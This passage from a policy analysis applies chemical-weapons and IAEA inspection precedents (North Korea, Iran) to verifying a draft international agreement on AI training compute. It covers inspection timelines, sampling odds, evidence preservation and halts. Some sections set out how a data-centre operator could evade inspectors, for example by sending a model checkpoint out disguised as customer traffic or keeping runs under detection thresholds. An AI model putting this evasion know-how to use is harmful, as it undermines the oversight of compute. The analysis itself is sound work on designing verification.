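None of these payments removes the accuser's commercial gain. The Ascend 910B was the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, so stopping its supply helped an American company whatever the security reasons. The H20 restriction hurt Nvidia and probably helped Huawei. An agreement could at least forbid the holding state from charging for a release. It could also require the accuser to hold an equal number of its own new chips during the check. This second rule would roughly double the cost of a hold, to between $13 million and $20 million for ten working days, and discourage some honest accusations as well as dishonest ones.

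Deemed consent would shorten the 36 hours that the draft gives a suspected country just to acknowledge a complaint. If its government did not answer within four hours, it would be treated as agreeing that a third country holding the chips could keep them and let inspectors open the crates. The four hours should run from when the message is sent over an agreed channel, so that the government gains nothing by ignoring it. Each government would need officials on duty day and night, and a missed message would cost the buyer of 10,000 chips $0.5 million to $0.7 million a day. The suspected government could still refuse, but it would have to do so openly and on the same day.

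## Demanding immediate inspection and preserving the evidence

Inspectors can open a crate of chips in a foreign port without entering the suspected country, but they have to go inside a data centre to learn what it has been computing. A demand for entry is itself an interim measure, because it restricts the suspected party as soon as the notice arrives, before anyone has found a violation. The host has to let foreigners in and account for whatever leaves the site. The restriction lasts a fixed time and ends with a report.

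Without switching off any chips, the demand first stops evidence from leaving, so that the team still has something to inspect when it arrives.

An immediate inspection is less reversible than it looks. The inspectors leave and the site reopens, but an inspector who has seen a company's training methods or an army's data can't forget them. Much of the law on inspections deals with that problem.

### The chemical weapons procedure, hour by hour

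The most detailed model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Any of its 193 members can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The treaty's inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The rules are in Article IX of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* and in a long annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

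The accuser sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-state Executive Council at the same time. It must name the rule it thinks the host has broken and provide the information behind its concern. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the team travels, so the host may get as little as 12 hours' warning.

The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote for the inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The Council's deliberations may not delay the team.

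The clock then runs from the team's arrival at an airport or other point of entry.

| Hours after arrival | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| −12 | The Director-General has told the host which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | The host has started recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | The host has accepted the perimeter the accuser drew, or proposed another |
| 36 | The host has brought the team to the perimeter, where the inspectors take over the watch on the exits |
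| 108 | The host has let the team inside |
| 192 | The team has finished, unless the host agrees to more time |

Hours 36 to 108 are for negotiating the perimeter. The host can propose a different one, but it must contain the whole of the original, so the host can keep the inspectors further away without excluding any building. If the two sides can't agree within 72 hours, the host's perimeter stands, but the host must still give the inspectors access to the area the accuser named. During the negotiation, the inspectors can film the exits, search departing vehicles and take air and soil samples in a strip 50 metres wide.

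Inspectors get access faster at declared sites. The host must bring them to the perimeter within 24 hours and, for most declared plants, let them in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

The procedure can take 120 hours from notice to access at an undeclared site and 39 hours at a declared plant. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would do 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 120 hours and 1.4 × 10²⁴ in 39. Both amounts exceed the draft AI agreement's limit for a new model, so an inspection demand on this timetable would have to come with a halt.

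The treaty's reporting deadlines also suggest when such a halt could end. The inspection team has 72 hours after its return to submit a preliminary report, and the final report can take about 50 days more. If the chips stayed off from the notice until the preliminary report, they would be idle for up to 11.5 days plus the journey home. Idling 10,000 H100s for 11.5 days would cost $5.5 million to $8.3 million at 2025 rental prices. Waiting for the final report would cost about five times as much, so it makes sense to lift the halt after the preliminary report if that report raises no concern.

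### What the host may hide

Under managed access, the host and the inspectors negotiate how much the team sees in each place. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, limit chemical tests to showing whether a listed substance is present, or limit the inspectors to a share of the buildings, which they choose at random. It may not use these powers to conceal a violation. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item is not part of a violation, for example by lifting part of a cover.

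One item on the list allows the host to log off its computers and turn off devices that display data. Computers are incidental in a chemical plant, where the evidence is in the pipes, but they hold almost all the evidence in a data centre, so this measure would ruin an inspection there.

The other techniques carry over better. A test for the presence or absence of a chemical resembles a program that reads the logs on the site and reports only whether any job exceeded the permitted FLOP. Random selection works too, because large runs need many servers. If a secret run used a share *f* of the servers and inspectors examined *n* of them at random, the chance that they would hit at least one is

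1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Examining 30 servers gives inspectors a 96 per cent chance of finding one used in the run if the run used a tenth of the site, but only a 26 per cent chance if it used a hundredth. At a site with 10,000 chips, a hundredth is 100 chips, which would need 116 days to reach the limit for a new model. The host could therefore keep about 98 per cent of its 1,250 eight-chip servers closed to the inspectors, who would still very probably catch a run big enough to be urgent. The inspectors have to pick the servers themselves, without notice, or the operator will remove the evidence from the ones it expects them to open.

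### Why no state has asked for one

*The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) notes that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. There is no public sign of a request since 2021 either, although members have suspected violations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) begins with the April 2018 attack on Douma, where a gas cylinder dropped from a Syrian government helicopter killed about 43 people.

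One explanation is that states don't invoke these inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari make this claim in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), a post they wrote after a research sprint at Uppsala University, but they list no cases to support it. Syria, which Russia protected, fits the claim. However, a patron needs 31 votes to block an inspection, so states must be afraid of retaliation or of the host refusing.

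Sudan fits less well. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2026), posted by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, Britain said it was concerned by allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan and asked the country to finish its national investigation. Sudan has foreign backers, but none that protects it as Russia protected Syria.

Another explanation, from Bertha, is that the longer the procedure goes unused, the more attention the first case will attract and the more an inconclusive result would damage the institution. That explains why the procedure remains unused, but not why it went unused in the first few years, when the United States publicly accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons and still did not ask for an inspection.

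States also had substitutes for challenge inspections, such as the special missions they set up for Syria. These missions reached findings but were slow. The OPCW's team first visited the Douma site two weeks after the attack, whereas challenge inspectors would have had to get inside within about five days of notice.

The accuser's incentives probably explain more than any of this. The accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, and the host then has up to five days to clean up. If the team finds nothing, the accused can say that inspectors have cleared it, and the Council may consider charging the accuser for an abusive request. A government with good intelligence may do better by publishing it and imposing sanctions.

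An AI agreement would create the same incentives unless it made requests routine. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year, and they made more than 300 in total. A visit didn't imply an accusation, because each side was going to use its quota anyway. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a yearly maximum of 20 but no minimum. A minimum of four or five might do more to keep the procedure usable, because an inspection prompted by real suspicion could then pass as a routine one.

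### Short-notice access and special inspections at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on its own initiative, so no state has to accuse another. The Additional Protocol, which states can add to their basic agreement with the agency, lets inspectors visit places that ordinary inspections don't cover. They do this to check for undeclared nuclear material or to resolve an inconsistency in the state's reports.

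The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a visit. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies says in its *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) that the minimum falls to two hours for any place on a site where inspectors are already making certain other visits. The agency may give even less notice in exceptional circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

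The two-hour rule would suit declared data centres, where the draft agreement already puts inspectors on site. In two hours, 10,000 chips do 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the limit for modifying an existing model. In the same time, 100,000 chips do 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is seven times that limit but still below the limit for training a new model.

The Protocol applies only to states that have accepted it. In a state with only the basic agreement, the agency can request a special inspection when the information it gets from the state and from routine visits is not adequate. It must consult the state, which has to agree to the access. If the agency's Board of Governors decides that access is essential and urgent, the state is obliged to provide it without delay, but the agency has no means of forcing it to.

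Romania invited a special inspection in 1992, after the fall of its communist government. North Korea received the only demand that a government resisted.

### North Korea in 1993 and Syria after 2007

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, in 1990. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and the samples' chemistry suggested several rounds of separation over three years. American satellite photographs showed two nearby sites that looked like stores for the waste, one of them disguised. Testing the waste would have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really made.

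On 9 February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both places. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme. On 25 February the Board, which had seen the photographs, called on North Korea to grant access and asked Blix to report back within a month. On 12 March North Korea gave the three months' notice needed to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to make nuclear weapons.

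The Board found North Korea in breach of its obligations on 1 April and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. The inspectors did not get into the two sites, and the dispute eventually led to the 1994 freeze.

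So the mildest measure available, a request to inspect, led North Korea to give notice of withdrawal in 31 days. This counts against the idea that reversible steps avoid escalation, but it isn't a clean test, because North Korea also objected to a large American and South Korean military exercise that began that March, and a state hiding plutonium had reason to resist any demand that would expose it. An innocent state would have had much less to lose by allowing the inspection.

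The Board reached its finding without seeing the waste, on the ground that North Korea had prevented the agency from checking. A demand for inspection can therefore settle a suspicion even if the host refuses, provided the agreement already says that refusal counts as a breach.

North Korea also destroyed evidence openly. In May 1994 it began unloading the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors wanted to set aside selected rods because their composition would show how long they had been in the reactor, and so whether North Korea had secretly removed earlier fuel. North Korea unloaded the rods too fast for that and didn't keep track of their positions. In early June Blix reported that the reactor's history could no longer be reconstructed.

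The agency did not ask for a special inspection in Syria. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, and the United States later said it had been a nearly finished reactor. Syria cleared the rubble and put up a new building. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused to let them return or see three other places thought to be connected. It had not accepted the Additional Protocol, so the 24-hour rule didn't apply.

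In principle, the case for a special inspection was strong, but the building no longer existed, and after 1993 the agency's leaders had reason to expect a refusal that they could not punish. In 2011 the Board found Syria in breach, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, but the Security Council took no action. The agency did not take samples at the three other places until 2024, when it found uranium particles at one of them.

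Those particles had survived for about 17 years. Evidence in a data centre is less durable, because the operator can overwrite a log or delete a trained model in minutes. An inspectorate that waits a month for an answer, as the Board was prepared to do in 1993, would probably find nothing.

### What to preserve in a data centre

The best evidence of a forbidden training run is the model checkpoint, so an operator that deletes the evidence usually loses the model too and has to train it again. A demand for inspection is useful even against a host that intends to cheat, as long as no copy of the checkpoint has left the building. Preventing copies from leaving is therefore more urgent than preventing deletion.

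The table lists the main kinds of evidence for a site with 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers. The times are rough estimates.

| Evidence | What it shows | How fast it can vanish | Time to secure | Time to examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip memory | What the chips are doing now | Seconds, if the power goes | Minutes | About a day |
| Checkpoints | Whether a new model exists and how far its training has got | Minutes | Minutes, by sealing the storage | Hours |
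| Job and activity logs | Who ran what, when, and how hard the chips worked | Minutes | An hour or so | One to three days |
| Power and network records | Whether the chips were busy and exchanging data as training requires | Minutes on site, longer at the power company | Hours | Hours |
| Chip serial numbers | Whether someone has removed, swapped or altered chips | Hours, by truck | As soon as someone watches the exits | About ten hours for ten inspectors |

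*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists similar things for inspectors to check, including chip identifiers, activity logs, signs of tampering and whether the site uses only approved types of chip. The last row is based on an assumed five minutes per server.

Halting a job by cutting the power at once, as an accuser might well demand, would erase the chips' memory, which holds the most direct evidence of what was running. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of this memory, which would take about two minutes to copy to disk at an assumed 5 gigabytes a second. Inspectors already on site could have 30 randomly chosen servers copied at the same time and then let the operator stop the job and shut down. In those two minutes, 10,000 chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is negligible.

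The copies would have to stay in the building, since the draft forbids inspectors to take data out of a training facility. Inspectors can instead compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The operator keeps the file under seal and the inspectors keep the hash. If the file still produces the same hash a week later, nobody has edited it. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it also can't show whether the logs were accurate when the inspectors arrived, so they need to compare the logs with records the operator doesn't control. The power company's meter readings are the obvious choice, though a government running the secret project could have those altered too.

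Rerunning a declared workload tests the operator's account more directly. Suppose the operator says that the extra traffic at the hypothetical data centre came from a permitted simulation that ran for three days. The test could run as follows:

1. The operator hands over the program, its input and the intermediate results it saved along the way.
2. The inspectors pick some short stretches at random, each between one saved result and the next.
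3. They run those stretches again on chips they trust and compare the outcome with what the operator saved.
4. They add up all the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done in three days and with the electricity they used.

Reruns can show only that the declared job is real, so the fourth step checks whether a second job ran beside it. If the simulation accounts for a fifth of the site's capacity but the power meter shows every chip working hard, four-fifths of the computing is unexplained.

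The test takes less computing than the original job because it reruns only a sample. Three days on 10,000 chips is 720,000 chip-hours, and rerunning one per cent of that would take 7.2 hours on 1,000 chips, or three days on 100. The formula for random servers applies here too, so if 30 stretches were checked, an operator that had faked a tenth of the record would escape detection about 4 per cent of the time. Large parallel calculations rarely give exactly the same digits twice, so small differences don't prove a lie, and the parties would have to agree on a tolerance beforehand.

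Altogether, an inspection at a declared site might take two to four days if the operator cooperates, about as long as the 84 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inside a site's perimeter. Recruiting inspectors may be a bigger obstacle than time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

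### The draft agreement's 24 hours

The draft AI agreement allows 24 hours between notice and access, a fifth of the chemical treaty's maximum, and there is no bargaining over a perimeter. While waiting for access, officials may search both people and vehicles leaving the site, whereas chemical inspectors may not search people or their private cars. Searching people matters more for AI because a disk holding a trained model fits in a pocket, unlike a drum of nerve agent.

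But inspectors may not arrive in time to do the searches. The draft suggests that a team should be able to reach any large declared cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. If the team flies for 12 hours and then needs the full 12 on the ground, it arrives just as the site has to give access, and the exits have been unguarded for the whole 24 hours. To guard them during that time, the agreement would need inspectors already stationed in each country, a few hours from the main sites. Until inspectors arrive, satellites can track trucks but can't detect what people carry out in their pockets.

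The draft also leaves the site's network connections open, and the chemical treaty gives no guidance on this because chemical weapons cannot be sent over a network. The checkpoint of a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 1.2 terabytes, assuming three four-byte numbers for each parameter. A line that carries 100 gigabits a second could send it off the site in about 96 seconds. Limiting the line's speed would not solve this. If each of 10,000 chips wrote 1,000 fragments of text a second, at four bytes each, the site's ordinary answers to customers would fill about 0.3 gigabits a second, and a checkpoint disguised as customer traffic could leave at that speed in a little over eight hours. As soon as the Council's call arrives, the operator would have to cut the outside connection completely or pass all traffic through a device that the inspectors control.

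The draft is looser than the treaty in other ways. It sets no maximum length for an inspection, so a host could fairly ask when the inspectors will leave. Both the accuser and the host must approve the team, so a host could stall by rejecting every name, although the draft tries to prevent this with agreed lists. Under the treaty, the OPCW's Director-General picks the team from a standing list and leaves out nationals of either state.

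### Who can start an inspection

The largest difference is in the voting. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council objects, and the accused has no vote. The draft requires the whole Council to agree, and the accused may make up half of it.

A government can also try to keep a suspected violator off an elected council. Britain argued in its 2025 *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* that Russia should not sit on the OPCW's Council because a state that breaks the treaty should not decide how to apply it. The draft offers no such remedy against either of its founding members, the United States and China.

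If a two-member Council copied the chemical rule, every request would succeed, because neither the accuser nor the accused could vote. That may be acceptable if something else deters frivolous requests. The head of the inspectorate could check that each request is complete, the annual maximum would limit harassment, and an accuser that abused the procedure could have to pay the costs.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international body that would watch power grids, chip exports and patterns in cloud use, and would inspect automatically when the computing data look anomalous. States could still request inspections, but after an anomaly no state would have to accuse a rival or reveal a spy, and a powerful ally would have no accuser to pressure. In the database they drew on, which covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, inspectors who work for an international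 institution use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to check on each other. This supports basing a regime on continuous monitoring, but it is not evidence for automatic triggers.

A trigger could produce too many false alarms. If an agreement covered 500 data centres and each produced one unexplained reading every two years, there would be 250 inspections a year. If each country could be inspected at most 20 times a year, two countries that held most of the sites between them would reach their limits by early March. A cheat who knew the trigger's threshold could stay just below it. The trigger would work least well at undeclared sites, where the veto does the most harm, because the host government supplies the power-grid data that might reveal them.

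Automatic inspection would also need a change to the draft. The Council can delegate powers to the inspectorate, but each member can veto the inspectorate's decisions, so China or the United States could cancel an automatic inspection after the fact. Both countries would have to give up that veto for inspections when they signed.

An anomaly could first require the operator to seal its storage, copy its logs and give the resident inspectors an explanation within a few hours. A full inspection team would come only if the explanation was inadequate, so a false alarm would cause little disruption and would not use up the annual allowance. At the hypothetical data centre, the tripled traffic would trigger these steps on Saturday, before an official noticed it on Monday. If the seals were in place within an hour, the 10,000 chips would have done about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which is below both limits.

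## Suspensions monitored by the IAEA in North Korea and Iran

The closest precedents for a halt under seals and cameras are nuclear. North Korea froze its plutonium programme from 1994 to 2002, and Iran suspended uranium enrichment from 2003 to 2006 and limited it from 2014. In each case the IAEA monitored the restrictions while it still had questions about the country's past nuclear work.

A country can make the material for a nuclear bomb in two ways. A reactor produces plutonium in its fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and bombs typically need about 90 per cent.

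### The freeze in North Korea

After refusing the 1993 special inspection, North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States on 21 October 1994. It had to freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and related plants within a month and let the IAEA monitor them, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Agreed Framework Text* (2021). In return, the United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, and to supply heavy fuel oil until the first was ready. North Korea would dismantle the frozen plants when the new reactors were complete.

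The freeze covered a small working reactor at Yongbyon, the plant that made its fuel, the reprocessing plant and two much larger reactors under construction. Fifteen cameras recorded around the clock, and metal seals showed whether anyone had opened or moved equipment. Two inspectors at a time typically served two-week missions. They usually announced a visit the evening before but could also carry out a surprise inspection within an hour, according to an IAEA account.

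Setting this up took much longer than a month. In 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the small reactor. The rods held enough plutonium for four or five bombs. Workers began canning them only in April 1996 and expected to finish in early 1997, according to a report by the agency's head, Hans Blix, in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996). The agency had to ask for changes to the storage racks so that inspectors could seal the cans under water.

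North Korea also refused some of the monitoring. It did not let the agency install equipment on the nuclear waste tanks or take samples at places the agency chose inside the reprocessing plant. It had agreed to let inspectors photograph a new production line there, but its operators kept objecting, and months later the inspectors still had no pictures.

### The question the freeze left open

The agency still wanted to know how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1992. In September 1995 it gave the government a paper listing the records and materials to preserve. North Korea answered that preservation should depend on progress with the new reactors, and that it would discuss the suspected waste sites when "the time comes". Blix warned that the chance to check the original declaration might disappear.

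A halt can preserve material without answering questions about it. Inspectors confirmed that the canned rods were used fuel, but North Korea did not allow the measurements that would have shown how much plutonium they contained. The agency would have had to reopen the cans later to measure it, at considerable cost and with less accurate results.

The IAEA and North Korea held 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main issues, according to the agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). In September 2000 the agency estimated that checking North Korea's declaration would take three to four years, but North Korea would not discuss a programme of work.

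The Framework gave North Korea little reason to hurry, since the deadline for full compliance was the delivery of the first reactor's key nuclear components, which by 2002 had slipped to mid-2005. Leaving the question open also gave North Korea a bargaining chip, which it would have lost by answering before the reactors were built. An interim measure should end when the check ends, but the timing of this check depended on the reactors' construction.

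The freeze still delayed North Korea's plutonium production considerably. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* (2003) puts the small reactor's capacity at about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, so eight years of operation would have produced about 48 kilograms, enough for eight to ten bombs. The other two reactors, which North Korea never completed, could have made 56 and 220 kilograms a year.

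### How the freeze ended

The freeze did not cover uranium enrichment. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a secret enrichment programme. North Korea later denied having admitted this. On 14 November the consortium building the new reactors announced that it would stop the oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment. Four weeks later North Korea declared the freeze over. The dates up to the inspectors' departure come from the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002).

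| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces the end of the freeze and asks the agency to remove its seals and cameras |
| 21 December | It cuts most of the seals at the reactor |
| 22 December | It cuts all the seals at the pond holding the fuel rods |
| 23–24 December | It removes seals at the fuel and reprocessing plants |
| 27 December | It tells the inspectors to leave |
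| 31 December | The last two inspectors are due to depart |
| Late February 2003 | The reactor is running again |
| End of June 2003 | By its own account, North Korea finishes reprocessing the rods |

The restart date comes from the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea Restarts Reactor*, and the claim about the rods comes from North Korea's state news agency, KCNA (2003). Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited with an American delegation in January 2004. He confirmed that the rods were no longer in the pond, according to a staff report for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, but could not confirm what had happened to them.

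The seals and cameras worked as intended, and the agency knew about each breach almost at once. Inspectors watched North Korean staff cover the cameras and turn them to the wall, and took home the cut seals and the recordings. But the monitoring gave other governments only information, and they had not agreed on any response that could take effect before the plants restarted.

The agency's mandate was also easy to dispute. When it proposed a meeting of technical experts, North Korea replied that the freeze came from its agreement with Washington, so there was nothing to discuss with the agency. It later declared that the inspectors' mission had ended automatically with the freeze. The agency answered that its safeguards agreement with North Korea still required inspectors, seals and cameras. An AI halt that two governments negotiated outside the main agreement would have the same weakness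 unless the main agreement itself gave inspectors the right to stay.

### Iran's voluntary suspensions

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA began to investigate, and in September 2003 its Board of Governors called on Iran to suspend enrichment-related work until the agency could give assurances about the programme. The Board could only ask, because neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's statute lets the agency require a country to suspend such work (Carnegie Endowment, 2006).

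Britain, France and Germany therefore negotiated with Iran, which said in the Tehran statement of 21 October 2003 that it would voluntarily suspend all enrichment and reprocessing activities "as defined by the IAEA". Iran also promised to sign the Additional Protocol.

The definition remained in dispute for the next year. Iran stopped running centrifuges in November but kept making and assembling parts for them. It agreed in February 2004 to stop this work too, but resumed it that summer and removed agency seals from its equipment. It also prepared to turn 37 tonnes of uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use, arguing that conversion was not enrichment.

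The Paris Agreement of November 2004 ended the dispute by listing the activities Iran would suspend. Iran would not make or import centrifuges or their parts, or assemble, install, test or operate them. It would not separate plutonium or build a plant to do so, and it would stop all tests and production at its conversion plants. Inspectors would verify the suspension from 22 November.

After agreeing to the suspension in Paris, Iran still asked to keep 20 centrifuges running for research, which nearly wrecked the deal. It dropped the request after winning changes to the Board's resolution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Says Iran Deal Is Not Reassuring*. One change stressed that Iran was acting voluntarily. The Paris text, which the IAEA (2004) circulated, had already called the suspension "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation".

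This wording helped Iran accept the suspension without giving up its claim to a right to enrich. It also meant that Iran could resume without breaching a legal obligation, since the agreement contained none on this point. The suspension would last "while negotiations proceed", and the agreement set no date or finding that would end it.

Iran and the Europeans disagreed about how the suspension should end. Days before the deal, the Iranian official Hossein Mousavian said Iran would accept a suspension to build confidence but not an indefinite one, according to IRNA's *Iran does not accept "Indefinite" enrichment suspension* (2004). The Europeans wanted "objective guarantees" that the programme was peaceful. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program* predicted that negotiating these would be contentious. In August 2005 the Europeans offered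 trade and nuclear cooperation if Iran gave up making its own fuel. Iran refused and restarted uranium conversion at Isfahan.

Iran ended its suspension in a more orderly way than North Korea. It told the IAEA beforehand and waited for inspectors to install extra cameras before it removed the seals on 10 August 2005. In January 2006 it removed the seals at Natanz and other sites, again with inspectors present. By April it had enriched uranium to about 3.5 per cent.

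The suspension had stopped enrichment for about 26 months and conversion for less than nine. Meanwhile, the agency investigated one of its main grounds for suspicion, the particles of highly enriched uranium that inspectors had found on Iranian equipment. Iran said the particles came from imported second-hand parts, and by September 2005 the agency's analysis largely supported this explanation for most of them. But other questions remained, and that month the Board found that Iran's earlier concealment had broken its safeguards agreement.

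Explaining the particles brought Iran no closer to the end of the suspension, because the Europeans wanted a promise about its future programme. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June 2026, when the government asked for commitments about later models before restoring access to the current ones.

Iran kept building facilities outside the scope of the suspension, including a heavy-water reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. Hassan Rouhani, its chief negotiator at the time, later said that Iran had used the period of talks to finish equipping the conversion plant at Isfahan. The earliest version of the suspension did not clearly cover conversion, so Iran could prepare the next stage of production while its centrifuges were stopped.

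### Resolution 1696

The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006. On 31 July the Council adopted Resolution 1696 by 14 votes to 1, with Qatar against. It gave Iran until 31 August to suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, including research, or face possible sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006).

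The Council acted under Article 40 of the UN Charter, which lets it order provisional measures, "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA" (text reproduced by the Acronym Institute). This made the agency's request a legal duty, with the agency verifying compliance.

Iran did not comply. The Council imposed sanctions in December 2006 and tightened them several times. Iran had started with a group of 164 centrifuges in the spring of 2006 and had installed about 19,000 by late 2013.

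Iran stopped its centrifuges voluntarily in 2003 but kept them running after the halt became mandatory in 2006. Circumstances had also changed, so this doesn't show that voluntary halts work better in general. In 2003 the United States had just invaded Iraq, and Iran's leaders had reason to fear that they were next. By 2006 the American army was struggling there, and Iran had a more confrontational president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. Still, the legal duty didn't bring about a halt by itself, and the threat of sanctions took years to produce one.

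### A halt with concessions on both sides

On 24 November 2013, Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on the Joint Plan of Action. It took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months, renewable by mutual consent. Each side made concessions that it could mostly reverse if the talks failed.

| Concession | Side | How that side could undo it |
|---|---|---|
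| Stop enriching above 5 per cent | Iran | Reconnect the centrifuges for higher enrichment |
| Install no more centrifuges and leave the idle ones off | Iran | Install more, or feed gas into the idle ones |
| Dilute half of the stock enriched to nearly 20 per cent and convert the rest to oxide | Iran | Enrich the diluted half again; turn the oxide back into gas |
| Suspend sanctions on petrochemicals, gold, cars and aircraft parts | Western powers | Reimpose them |
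| Release $4.2 billion of frozen oil revenue | Western powers | It could not, so it paid in eight instalments |

The instalments limited how much money the Western powers could lose if Iran broke the deal early. Two instalments depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran had diluted its uranium on schedule. The Western powers kept the main sanctions on oil and banking, so Iran still had a reason to negotiate.

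Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day, and also saw workshops where Iran made centrifuges. A dispute over scope arose again in November 2014, when the agency reported that Iran had fed gas into a new type of centrifuge at its research plant. American officials raised the issue, and Iran stopped. The dispute was settled quickly partly because inspectors were there to notice the test.

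Iran continued to enrich uranium to below 5 per cent throughout the interim deal. American officials estimated at the start that Iran would need only two or three months to make enough material for one bomb. The deal kept that period from shrinking while diplomats negotiated, and removing the 20 per cent stock lengthened it a little. The negotiators missed several deadlines, but neither side left the talks. The deal lasted almost two years and ended when its successor took effect in January 2016.

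This halt came closer to a workable interim measure than either earlier one. It had a written scope, an expiry date and burdens on both sides. But its purpose was to protect a negotiation. The IAEA investigated Iran's past weapons work separately and closed that inquiry in December 2015, concluding that Iran had carried out coordinated weapons research before the end of 2003.

### The 24-day limit and snapback

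The successor, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, limited Iran's programme for ten years or more and lifted most sanctions. It set a deadline for disputes over places that Iran had not declared:

1. The agency explains its concern in writing and asks Iran for clarification.
2. If the answer is inadequate, the agency requests access. Iran may offer another way to settle the matter.
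3. If the two have not agreed within 14 days, a commission of Iran, the six powers and the European Union has seven days to advise on a solution. Five of the eight votes are enough.
4. Iran has three days to carry out the advice.

Iran could vote on whether inspectors got access but could not block it, even with the support of Russia and China. That is a clear improvement on the draft AI agreement, in which the suspected country can block an inspection. But the procedure takes 24 days after the request for access, and 10,000 chips would do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, 20 times the draft's limit for a new model. Defenders of the Iran deal argued that uranium traces would survive any attempt to clean up within 24 days, but there is no similar assurance that deleted files would leave evidence.

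The deadline didn't settle the best-known access dispute of the following years. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two places under the Additional Protocol, and Iran refused until August. The agency took the matter to its Board instead of to the commission. By then the United States had left the deal, and without its vote the Europeans needed Russia, China or Iran to reach five votes. Inspectors eventually found uranium particles at both places.

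The deal's other innovation was snapback, a rule for bringing back the UN sanctions. Any party could notify the Security Council of serious non-compliance, and the old resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here it could veto only the continuation of relief, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by themselves.

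The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most Council members held that it had lost the right to do so when it left the deal in 2018. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions relief. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the old resolutions, including 1696, took effect again on 28 September. Russia and China do not accept that this was legal.

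The right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, so the Europeans had to act by mid-September or lose their strongest threat, even though Iran and the IAEA agreed that month on a plan for resuming inspections. An expiry date stops a restriction from continuing through neglect, but an expiry date on the power to impose a restriction can rush the decision to use it.

### Inspection in Iran at the end of 2026

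Monitoring in Iran had been weakening since 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Under a temporary arrangement, the IAEA's cameras kept recording at some sites while Iran kept the recordings, which it was to hand over if the United States lifted its sanctions. That never happened, and in June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the cameras. Recordings held only by the suspected party are of little use unless there is a settled rule for when it must release them.

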